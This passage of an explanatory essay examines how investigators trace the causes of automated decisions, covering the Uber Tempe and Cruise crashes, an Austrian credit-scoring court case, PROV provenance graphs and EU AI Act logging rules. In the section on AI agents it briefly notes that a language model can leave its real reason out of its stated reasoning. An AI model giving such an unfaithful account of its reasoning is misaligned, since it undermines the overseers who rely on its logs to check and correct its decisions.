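Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used the results to check whether PlanT 2.0's attention weights identify the objects that affect its plan. These weights control how much information passes from each object to the planned route, and researchers often read them as a list of what mattered. They identified the relevant objects fairly well on straight roads with one lane in each direction. They were less accurate on multi-lane roads and at junctions, where they missed objects that changed the plan and highlighted others with little or no effect, so a log of attention weights can't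 replace rerunning the planner.

The simulator matters most when an explanation describes what would have happened on the road. In another CEMA scenario, the car joins a road without giving way, and the passenger asks whether this could have caused a collision. The answer is no, because vehicle 1 was turning left and had stopped. This answer depends on IGP2's prediction of the other driver's behaviour, and rerunning the same simulator will only repeat the prediction. To test that prediction, an investigator would need to compare it with recordings of real drivers in similar situations. Claims about the planner's own choice are easier to check, provided the simulator runs the car's actual software and not an approximation.

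An engineer could test the method by secretly programming the car to move left before every junction, regardless of traffic. The car would change lane in all 100 simulated futures, which should at least stop CEMA from identifying vehicle 1 as the cause. But CEMA could not identify the real cause, because "junction ahead" is not among its candidates.

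## A fatal self-driving car collision reconstructed from its data

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, but Uber's software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, spent 20 months on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact, largely from data the car stored.

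### The last 5.6 seconds

Uber's software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of that kind of object (a vehicle normally follows its lane).

Two design rules mattered a great deal. The software stopped using an object's earlier positions whenever the object's classification changed. It also assigned no goal to an object classified as "other", so it predicted that the object would stay where it was.

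| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and the left lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | none |
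| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | none |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | detects an emergency but holds off braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | operator takes the steering wheel |

The software never predicted that Herzberg would cross the road, although a few seconds of her past positions would have shown that she was walking steadily across it. It discarded those positions each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software combined that history with the goal it assumed for a vehicle or bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

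The car slowed from almost 45 mph to 39 mph in the four seconds before it hit her. It had started to slow down for a right turn at the next junction, but someone with only a record of its speed might infer that it had begun to react to her.

### Why it didn't brake

The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, which triggered a one-second delay that Uber called action suppression. During the delay, the software did not brake while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began.

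Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little, because another rule allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether, and 1.2 seconds before impact it no longer could. The car would only have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown one second earlier. As with the two smoke detectors, testing the delay on its own might wrongly suggest that it was not a cause.

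Even removing both rules might not have saved her. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that a car braking within those limits would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

After the crash, Uber removed both rules, let the braking build up four times as fast, kept an object's history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. It then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation, Uber found that the new version would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is a counterfactual test of sorts, but it can't show which change made the difference, because Uber made all the changes at once,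 including some unrelated to the crash.

Volvo ran a test that isolates a cause better. The car had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo simulated the crash with this system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, repeated the scene on a track with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. That car either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. This is good evidence that switching off Volvo's system was one cause of the death.

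### What the car's data could not show

The data show that the software misclassified Herzberg, but not why. The NTSB states at one point that the software never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. This is hard to reconcile with the report's description of the design, in which crosswalks affected the path the software predicted for a pedestrian, not whether it recognised one. The NTSB later says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system. The bicycle may have caused the error. An engineer could test this by removing the bicycle from the recorded sensor data and rerunning the classifier.

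Uber supplied the rules that connected one entry to the next. The data show that Herzberg's tracking history was unavailable after each change of label, but someone had to tell the investigators that this was by design, not a fault. Uber also supplied the data and a playback of it, and Uber and Volvo each had a representative in the group that examined the automation. Investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders, but these did not record how Uber's software had classified her.

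The investigators needed several sources to work out what the operator had been doing. She told them that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the car's route, and that her own phone was in her purse. The tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it in the last 19 minutes before the collision. Footage from a camera facing her showed that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including about five of the last six seconds. The footage didn't show what she was looking at, but records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show throughout the trip.

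Investigators also returned to the road at night and found that the driver would have had a clear view. They calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The driver's inattention therefore passes the but-for test, at least in theory.

Interviews and documents showed the company's part in the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had no safety division, and supervisors rarely looked at the videos of operators, although a review of some of them had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy. The NTSB concluded that this poor safety culture contributed to the crash. That conclusion is reasonable, but nobody can test it by rerunning the evening with a better safety culture.

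The NTSB's formal statement of probable cause names the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It lists Uber's failings as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The discarded tracking history and the delayed braking appear among the detailed findings. Someone who read only the probable cause would learn why the operator didn't intervene, but not why the software needed her to. The NTSB was explaining the whole crash, which is a broader task than tracing a machine's decision.

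### A car that stopped and then drove on

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco. A Nissan driven by a human had first struck her and thrown her into the taxi's lane. The taxi stopped, then moved off with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's report, with many passages blacked out, as an appendix to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators. Exponent describes the following sequence, timed from the moment the taxi hit her:

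1. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors that the collision software relied on could see little of her except a raised leg. The software lost track of where she was.
2. At 0 seconds, the front bumper hit her at 18.6 mph. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.
3. At 1.78 seconds, the taxi came to a stop. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop. For a side impact, it was supposed to pull over in the outermost lane.
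4. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position as a stopping place.
5. At 1.83 seconds, it moved off and reached 7.7 mph.
6. At 5.8 seconds, a mismatch between the wheel speeds put the car into a fault state that made it stop. It came to rest at 8.8 seconds.

Exponent calls the software's mistaken record of a side impact the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. By this account, though, the car moved only because both faults were present. It would have stayed put if the software had recorded a frontal impact, and presumably also if the map had been correct. Exponent seems to have used "root" for the fault it considered more basic, since both made a difference.

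Exponent also ruled out misclassification as the cause of what the car did after the collision. The software had stopped reliably recognising the woman as a pedestrian, a failure similar to the one in the Tempe crash. But after a collision it treated everything except vehicles in the same way, so the right label would not have changed what the car did next. Without knowing this rule, the investigators could have blamed the wrong component.

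The car's final stop was a response to its wheels, but a bystander could easily have thought the car had detected the woman.

Exponent is less convincing on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the woman. It says in its summary that the taxi may have been unable to avoid her even if the software had reacted when the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. But Exponent also calculated that the taxi would have missed her completely if it had requested braking 0.78 seconds before the impact. Philip Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, uses that calculation in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* to argue that the taxi had enough time. He adds that the software had tracked both the Nissan and the woman without accounting for a possible collision between them.

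The first public account left out the dragging. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's communications staff drafted a note for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The car did stop, but only for about a twentieth of a second before it dragged the pedestrian. The staff didn't know about the dragging because their 14-second video ended before it. A 45-second video that showed it was ready at 2:14 a.m., but employees weren't told until 6:28.

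By then, an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Later that day, Cruise staff briefed regulators and other officials. The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that the staff played or tried to play the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and that poor internet connections probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The firm found no evidence of intent to mislead regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

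In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software. According to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the recall covered 950 vehicles, and the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path. Exponent had been asked about a single event, but the recall had to describe a type of event. The same cause could be given for both only because investigators knew the rule that made the car pull over after a supposed side impact.

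### What recorders are meant to keep

Cars have long carried event data recorders, which store a few seconds of data around a crash. The Volvo in Tempe had factory modules that saved 8 to 15 seconds of data, including its speed and seat belt data. The module for its driver-assistance systems recorded nothing about them because they were off. From these modules alone, investigators would have learned little more than that the car slowed slightly and hit someone.

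Newer rules add data that would help establish whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's input, requires a recorder that logs events such as the system switching on or off, a request for the driver to take over, and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. These records would not explain why the software acted as it did.

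In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would run continuously, and it would store what the robot sensed and relevant parts of its internal state. The idea fed into a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an organisation that writes technical standards. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft, which sets separate levels of "transparency" for users, accident investigators and three other groups. The word has a wider meaning here than disclosure, since it includes information about causes. For investigators, the levels build on one another:

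| Level | What the robot or its designers must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | a recording of the surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to motors and other actuators |
| 3 | the same in an open or industry-standard format, plus high-level decisions |
| 4 | the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | tools for visualising the log |

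Uber's car recorded much of what level 4 requires, because its data linked each predicted path to a classification. Investigators still needed Uber to play the data back. A standard format and visualisation tools could reduce this kind of dependence. Exponent could view Cruise's data frame by frame in Webviz, a visualisation tool that Cruise had developed, but also relied on Cruise's engineers to explain the system.

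Level 4 matters most for tracing and is the hardest to check, because a logged reason can be as wrong as any other explanation. Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting the standard worried about this and debated whether a bare log was enough or whether the system should put events in context, which could introduce errors or bias.

The levels for investigators, as Winfield and colleagues summarise them, also don't require anyone to preserve the software so that investigators can rerun it. Oddly, one of the levels for users calls for a robot that can answer "what would you do if…?", which is closer to a counterfactual test than anything on the investigators' list.

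### Questioning several components at once

Both cars had separate components for sensing, prediction and planning, so no single component contained the whole explanation. In the Cruise taxi, an explanation from the planner could have accurately given a side impact as its reason for pulling over, even though another component had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact.

*Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* (Winikoff, 2024) proposes tracing the cause of a collision by questioning the car about its decisions. In an imagined example, an investigator asks a self-driving car that has hit a pedestrian why it didn't stop. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it couldn't perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks further about the second reason and eventually learns that the car gave priority to avoiding the vehicles around it because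 its image software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human. The pedestrian was carrying packages that hid part of their body.

The first answer is accurate but incomplete. A passenger who heard only this answer would conclude that the car had recognized a person and had no safe way to avoid them. The investigator's follow-up questions reveal a fixable fault.

In Winikoff's design, each component has its own black box and its own explainer, much like the home robot in *HEXAR*. The user sees a single interface, which passes each question to the right explainer. An answer can link to another component. For example, "because the object was not a person" links to the image software. These links require each black box to record which information came from which component.

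For the Tempe crash, a chain of questions might trace the lack of braking to the late detection of an emergency, then to the predicted path, and then to the changing labels and discarded history. The NTSB followed roughly this route. Finding what caused the misclassification itself would be harder. Winikoff suggests that an explainer could run the component again on the same image or altered versions of it. This requires the same version of the software, and by September 2018 Uber's newer version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, so testing it would not have explained the original error.

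Questions about why the car didn't do something, such as brake, are also hard to answer. It is fairly easy to tag an action with the component that chose it, but there is no component to tag for an action the car didn't take. The black boxes would have to store the options that each component rejected, or the explainers would have to explore them afterwards. Winikoff leaves this open, along with how to prevent tampering and how to verify that an answer is honest. His paper presents a design and a list of research problems, and he hasn't tested the design on a crash.

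### The investigator and the person in the car

Investigators don't have to trust any single source. In Tempe, they checked the operator's account against a tablet, a camera and a streaming service. In San Francisco, a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood that showed, independently of the taxi's sensors, how far it had moved. Investigators can also ask for a simulation, or wait months for an answer. But the company often owns the data and the only software that can replay it. Exponent states that it can't guarantee the accuracy or completeness of what Cruise supplied.

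The person in the car has almost none of this information. The Tempe operator's only warning was a sound 0.2 seconds before the impact, signalling that the car was starting to slow down. The sound did not indicate why the car was slowing, and it came too late to be of use.

A single sentence can still help if it states the belief behind the decision. Suppose the Cruise taxi, which was empty, had sent its remote staff the message "I am pulling over because something hit my side." Anyone who had seen the video of the woman on the hood would have known the belief was false. A vaguer message, such as "I am pulling over for safety," would have given them no specific belief to check against the video.

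The remote staff would also have needed time to object. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved again without their approval, because it had probably just hit someone and lost track of her. The staff were connected to the car's cameras within five seconds of the impact, but the car had waited only a twentieth of a second before driving on.

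## An automated credit refusal explained from the origin of its data

Someone who fails an automated credit check has time to ask why, unlike the people in and around the two cars, but still depends on a company for the answer. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy.

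CK asked for "meaningful information about the logic involved", to which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had told CK enough, although it had told her nothing new since the ruling. Her challenge to that refusal led to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on how much a person in her position must be able to learn.

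### What the company told her

Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". If these were her age, sex and address, each would have counted equally towards the score. To work out which had lowered it, she would still need to know how many points each had earned her.

The bigger problem was that the score was very good. CK could reasonably infer from it that her credit rating had not caused the refusal, but the operator had refused her because of that rating. The Vienna court hearing her case saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's information was false. The company may have produced one result for the operator and sent CK another.

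The Vienna court appointed an expert to decide what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value given to each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The ranges matter for tracing because if, for example, everyone aged 25 to 35 gets the same points, correcting an age from 27 to 29 can't change the score.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer against other people's results, in at least 25 comparable cases scored by the same rule, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), the opinion that the court's Advocate General (an independent adviser) gave before the judges ruled. This would test the explanation, because a formula the company hadn't used would probably fail to reproduce those scores. It would also reveal other people's data, so the Vienna court asked whether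 a judge could do the checking instead.

### What the court held

The Court of Justice ruled that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A company can't meet this duty by sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, since neither is concise and intelligible enough. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

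For credit profiles, the court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which amounts to giving them the outcome of a counterfactual test. This was only a suggestion, and the Vienna court was free to find such an explanation sufficient.

Richard de la Tour had proposed a stricter standard, under which CK could check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The judgment doesn't repeat this phrase, but its words "actually applied" rule out describing a method the company didn't use. The court added that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it sent CK and her real profile.

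Under the judgment, whether the data were correct is a separate matter, which CK could check through her right to see the data. She might therefore need both the explanation and the data to trace the refusal. If a company believes an answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much to pass on. A judge might then be able to test an explanation that the customer has to accept without checking.

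The judgment leaves the facts to the Vienna court and doesn't establish why CK's rating was so low. It also doesn't specify what records companies should keep, though the EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems.

### A graph of a refusal

A provenance record could have shown which score the operator relied on. The most widely used format is PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) describes the history of a thing with three basic types:

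- An **entity** is a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as a credit report.
- An **activity** happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities, such as calculating a score.
- An **agent** bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. It can be a person, an organisation or running software, and doesn't need beliefs or goals like those of the coffee-fetching agent.

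Relations connect them. Their names are in the past tense because they describe what happened, not what may or will happen.

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used | an activity began to make use of an entity |
| wasGeneratedBy | an activity finished producing an entity |
| wasDerivedFrom | someone or something made an entity by transforming, updating or building on another |
| wasAttributedTo | an agent bears responsibility for an entity |
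| wasAssociatedWith | an agent had a role in an activity |
| actedOnBehalfOf | an agent did something for another agent, which keeps some of the responsibility |

Take an invented customer, Eva, who applies for a phone contract in 2026. A debt register lists an unpaid bill of €300 from March 2023. Eva paid it that June, but nobody updated the register. A second record, also from 2023, gives the time she has lived at her address as one year, when it is now four. The operator's software refuses her application, and the graph contains these links:

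| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| refusal | wasGeneratedBy | threshold check |
| threshold check | used | score |
| score | wasGeneratedBy | score calculation |
| score calculation | used | debt record |
| score calculation | used | address record |
| debt record | wasAttributedTo | debt register |
| address record | wasAttributedTo | address supplier |
| score calculation | wasAssociatedWith | credit agency |

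Every link leads from a result to something that came before it or to whoever was responsible. To find the old bill, a program starts at the refusal and walks backwards:

1. The refusal came from the threshold check.
2. The threshold check used the score.
3. The score came from the score calculation.
4. The score calculation used the debt record.
5. The debt record came from the debt register and dates from March 2023.

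The date shows that the record is old, but not that it is wrong. Only Eva, who has the receipt, can supply that.

In CK's case, the second step would have led to the score that the operator used. If she received a different score that was not on the path, and the graph was complete, that score could not have caused the refusal.

### From the path to a sentence

Few customers want to read a graph. In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) worked with the UK's data protection regulator to turn such graphs into sentences for a simulated loan company. Each type of explanation has a query that finds the relevant parts of the graph and a template with gaps for the query's results.

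For Eva, the query could follow the links back from the refusal and return every outside record, with its supplier and date. The template might be "To decide on your application, we used [record], which [supplier] last updated in [date]." One of the resulting sentences would be:

"To decide on your application, we used a record of an unpaid €300 bill, which the debt register last updated in March 2023."

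Eva can act on this explanation because she now knows which record to dispute and who holds it. She will probably also infer that the bill was the reason for the refusal, although the explanation doesn't include a reason.

One of the loan company's cases shows that such an inference can be badly wrong. The company's software predicts the probability that a borrower won't repay. It rejects applications above 50%, approves those below 20% and sends the rest to a loan officer, whose decisions the researchers simulated. For application 48, the probability was 35%. According to the graph, the software recommended approval, and the officer used this recommendation along with the application, the credit history and a credit score, then rejected the loan.

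In a sample explanation for a different application, the officer's decision "was based on" the same four items. With that wording, the applicant in case 48 would probably conclude, mistakenly, that the computer had advised against the loan. Every item listed would be correct, but the template leaves out the information in the graph that is needed to correct the mistake.

The researchers and the regulator's experts identified 13 categories of question about a loan decision, such as where the data came from and whether they were accurate and up to date. The prototype could answer eight. Huynh and colleagues left out questions about fairness and bias because those terms had no agreed definitions, and others because the answers depended on human processes outside the software. They left the question of whether applicants would find the explanations acceptable for future work.

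In a follow-up paper, *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (2022), Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues developed the approach into a procedure for software engineers. They applied it to credit card applications and the allocation of school places, with advice from a credit agency and a local education authority. Since they couldn't obtain real personal data, they simulated both decision systems. They measured development time, which was as low as two hours per sentence, but did not evaluate the explanations, which they considered outside the paper's scope.

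These results are encouraging about cost, but they provide no evidence that a customer can find the cause of a refusal. In one sample sentence, a credit card applicant learns that the automated system considers the application and a credit agency's score. The bank could send the same sentence to someone it had accepted. Huynh and colleagues chose templates over generative AI partly because explanations required by law must not mislead. Templates avoid invented facts, but application 48 shows that a selection of true facts can also mislead.

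### Used, or made the difference

PROV distinguishes between using an entity and deriving something from it. In an example from the W3C, an artist mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. A chain of "used" and "wasGeneratedBy" links is necessary for a derivation but not sufficient, because the earlier entity must also have influenced the later one. PROV doesn't specify how to establish that influence, so whoever writes "wasDerivedFrom" in the graph must already know about it.

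As Cheney found, a complete graph can rule out causes but can't confirm them. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, which they call "syntactic usage". The software may receive data that don't affect its decision.

A toy scoring rule shows what is missing. Let D be 1 if the register lists an unpaid debt and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the number of years at the current address, up to a maximum of five. The rule is

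Score = 50 − 30D + 2Y

With the two outdated records, D and Y are both 1, so Eva scores 22. With correct records, D would be 0 and Y would be 4, for a score of 58. The table shows the operator's decision after each correction for three possible pass marks.

| Records corrected | Score | Pass mark 25 | Pass mark 40 | Pass mark 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 22 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| address only | 28 | accept | refuse | refuse |
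| debt only | 52 | accept | accept | refuse |
| both | 58 | accept | accept | accept |

If the pass mark is 40, only the debt record made the difference. Eva is still entitled to have her address corrected, but that won't get her the phone. With a pass mark of 25, correcting either record would have been enough. With a pass mark of 55, she would have needed both corrections, so under Halpern's stricter definition the cause is the pair of errors, as with the two smoke detectors.

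Eva's graph has the same links in all three cases. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues) cites definitions of traceability that concern record-keeping, and under those definitions Eva's refusal is traceable whatever the pass mark. In the 2021 sense, it is traceable only if she can find out which records mattered.

For that, someone has to keep the scoring rule and the pass mark as well as the inputs, which is close to what Cheney asked of a useful record. A PROV graph can include them by linking an activity to a "plan", meaning the steps that an agent intended to follow. The loan company's graph links each automated recommendation to the trained model in this way. But the link only identifies the model, so the company also has to keep a copy that it can run.

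A counterfactual test can mislead Eva too if the company chooses what to vary. Suppose the rule also awards 20 points for an income above €3,000 a month, and Eva earns €2,500. The company could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her if she had earned more, since her score would have been 22 + 20 = 42 and the pass mark is 40. The Court of Justice suggested giving this kind of information, and her income did affect the result. Yet Eva might conclude that she was too poor for the contract, when the company would have accepted her on her present income if the debt register had been up to date.

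The provenance graph gives her a list of records to check, including the debt record, which she might not otherwise know exists. Once she has found the errors, the company can correct them one at a time and then together, and rerun the decision each time. Without the reruns, she might spend months correcting her address without knowing whether that error affected the refusal.

### Prompts and model outputs in the graph

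Since 2025, researchers have extended PROV to AI agents, which use language models to choose actions and call software tools. Unlike in Eva's case, the rule that links the inputs to the decision is unreadable. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) represents an AI agent as a kind of PROV agent, each tool use and model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. The graph also stores the model's name, its provider and settings such as temperature, which controls how much its answers vary at random.

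One example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. After each layer, sensors send data to a physics simulation, which tests possible settings for the next layer, and another program scores the results. An AI agent then uses the language model GPT-4o to pick a setting. That choice becomes part of the input for the following layer, so a mistake can affect later layers.

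If the choice for layer 2 looks wrong, an engineer can trace the decision back to the tool that produced it, then to the model call, and read the exact prompt and response. Another query looks for the origin of faulty data and follows the links forward to every result the data may have affected. Some agent software already records prompts and responses, but typically keeps them separate from the rest of the workflow. The graph connects them to the sensor readings that came before and the printed layers that came after.

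Souza and colleagues describe their evaluation as preliminary. They ran example queries on a workflow that imitates the printer's, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. The queries retrieved the linked items, but the researchers didn't measure how often an engineer could find a planted error.

Long chains make that harder. Each decision uses the previous one, so the history of layer 1,000 includes 999 earlier decisions, most of which may have made no difference to it. One of the example queries takes a shortcut and retrieves the response to find the reasoning behind a decision. But a language model can leave the real reason out of its stated reasoning, and the graph would record that reasoning as given.

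To find out whether a faulty score led to the bad setting, an engineer could correct the score in the stored prompt and send it to the model again. Because the model may answer the same prompt differently each time, the engineer would need to send both versions repeatedly and compare the results. If the model picks the bad setting in 18 of 20 runs with the faulty score and 17 of 20 with the correct one, the score probably made little difference. If the second figure is 2 of 20, the score probably mattered a great deal. The test applies to the original decision only if the provider still offers the same version of the model.

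## The European Union's logging rules for high-risk AI

An engineer can rerun a system's decision only if someone kept the inputs and the software. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, requires companies to build logging into "high-risk" systems to make them traceable.

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, law enforcement and employment. The employment uses include software that filters job applications. Under the Act, the company that sells this software under its own name is the provider, and the employer that uses it to screen applicants is the deployer.

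### What the log has to contain

*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, is short. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, with "a level of traceability" that suits its intended purpose. The events have to be relevant to at least one of these tasks:

- spotting situations in which the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has changed it substantially since its assessment
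- helping the provider monitor the system after selling it
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

Explaining a decision to the person it affects is not on the list.

Article 12 specifies the log's contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. That log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It need not include input data that produced no match, so an investigator could look up the photograph behind a false match but might find no record of a face that the software wrongly failed to match.

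The Act's list does not apply to every high-risk system. For a recruitment filter, for example, the provider has to work out which events matter. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide, mistakenly gives much the same four items as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The logging rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but shortly before then an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply to Annex III systems, including recruitment filters, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028.

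One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Under the Act, a system is presumed to meet a requirement if it conforms to a "harmonised" standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal) that covers it. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one such standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

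Two of the unfinished documents concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging events in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it and connects it to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and that the European one had gone out for comment. According to its catalogue entry, the European standard is due to be published on 30 May 2027, six months before providers of recruitment filters have to comply.

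*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines what traceability means in Article 12. Traceability is the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system that filters applicants could pass both checks and still reject someone for a bad reason.

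The draft handles absences better than many logs do, because it counts an expected change that does not occur as an event. The car's failure to brake in the Tempe crash would qualify. An employer's log could record that nobody opened an application the filter had marked for human review. According to the draft, events can also form a causal chain. As with the sprinkler's log, though, the entries alone don't show which links are causal.

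*EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German technical association VDE, summarises an earlier draft of the international standard. Routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention would all trigger logging. The logs would mostly record details of errors: codes, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times and the identity of components and users. These details would help an engineer debug a crash, but a filter that marks down good applicants for taking time off to raise children may never produce an error message.

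### How long logs last and who may see them

The Act requires providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period. For systems that could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require companies to keep logs for longer, until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

Keeping records for six months is short for a rejected applicant, who may learn a year later from a newspaper that the filter penalised people like her. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years, so a general description of the filter can still be available after the record of how it handled her application is gone.

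National authorities can demand the logs from a provider if they give reasons. Under the draft that VDE describes, each organisation's rules determine who can read, write or delete entries. Outsiders get access only if they have permission, can keep the logs secure and confidential, and delete them once they no longer need them. Article 12 gives the applicant no access to the logs. She may be able to get her personal data from the log through the GDPR, as CK could in the Austrian credit case, but that data won't include the scoring rule.

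### A rejected applicant

Take an invented applicant, Nadia, who applies for an accounting job. The employer's filter scores each application from 0 to 100 and proposes to reject anyone below 60. Its log contains these entries about her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | application 2071 arrives |
| 09:14:03 | model version 3.2 gives it a score of 54 |
| 09:14:03 | score is below 60, so status changes to "reject" |
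| 16:30:10 | recruiter opens a list of 212 proposed rejections |
| 16:30:50 | recruiter confirms all 212 |

This log is more detailed than anything Article 12 spells out for recruitment, so it is a generous test of the rules.

An auditor, someone entitled to examine records to check whether people followed the rules, could use these five lines to confirm that version 3.2 is the one the provider had assessed and that the filter applied the pass mark correctly. She would also notice that the recruiter spent 40 seconds on 212 people, less than a fifth of a second each, which is too fast for anyone to read an application. She could reasonably conclude that the score decided the outcome and that the human review was a formality.

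That conclusion depends on the last two entries, which concern the recruiter rather than the software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI share work, because many serious failures come from confused roles, poor delegation or neglected oversight. If Nadia's log had stopped at 09:14:03, the auditor could not have told whether the recruiter had been careful.

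So the auditor can trace the rejection to the score, but can't tell from the log why the score was 54. Nadia took a two-year career break, she lacks a certificate that the advertisement mentioned, and her CV has an unusual layout that the software may have misread. Any of these could have lowered the score, and the five lines in the log would be the same.

The auditor could try comparing many applicants. Suppose she matches the log to 1,000 applications and finds the following:

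| Applicants | Number | Rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| with a career break | 200 | 140 | 70% |
| without a career break | 800 | 320 | 40% |

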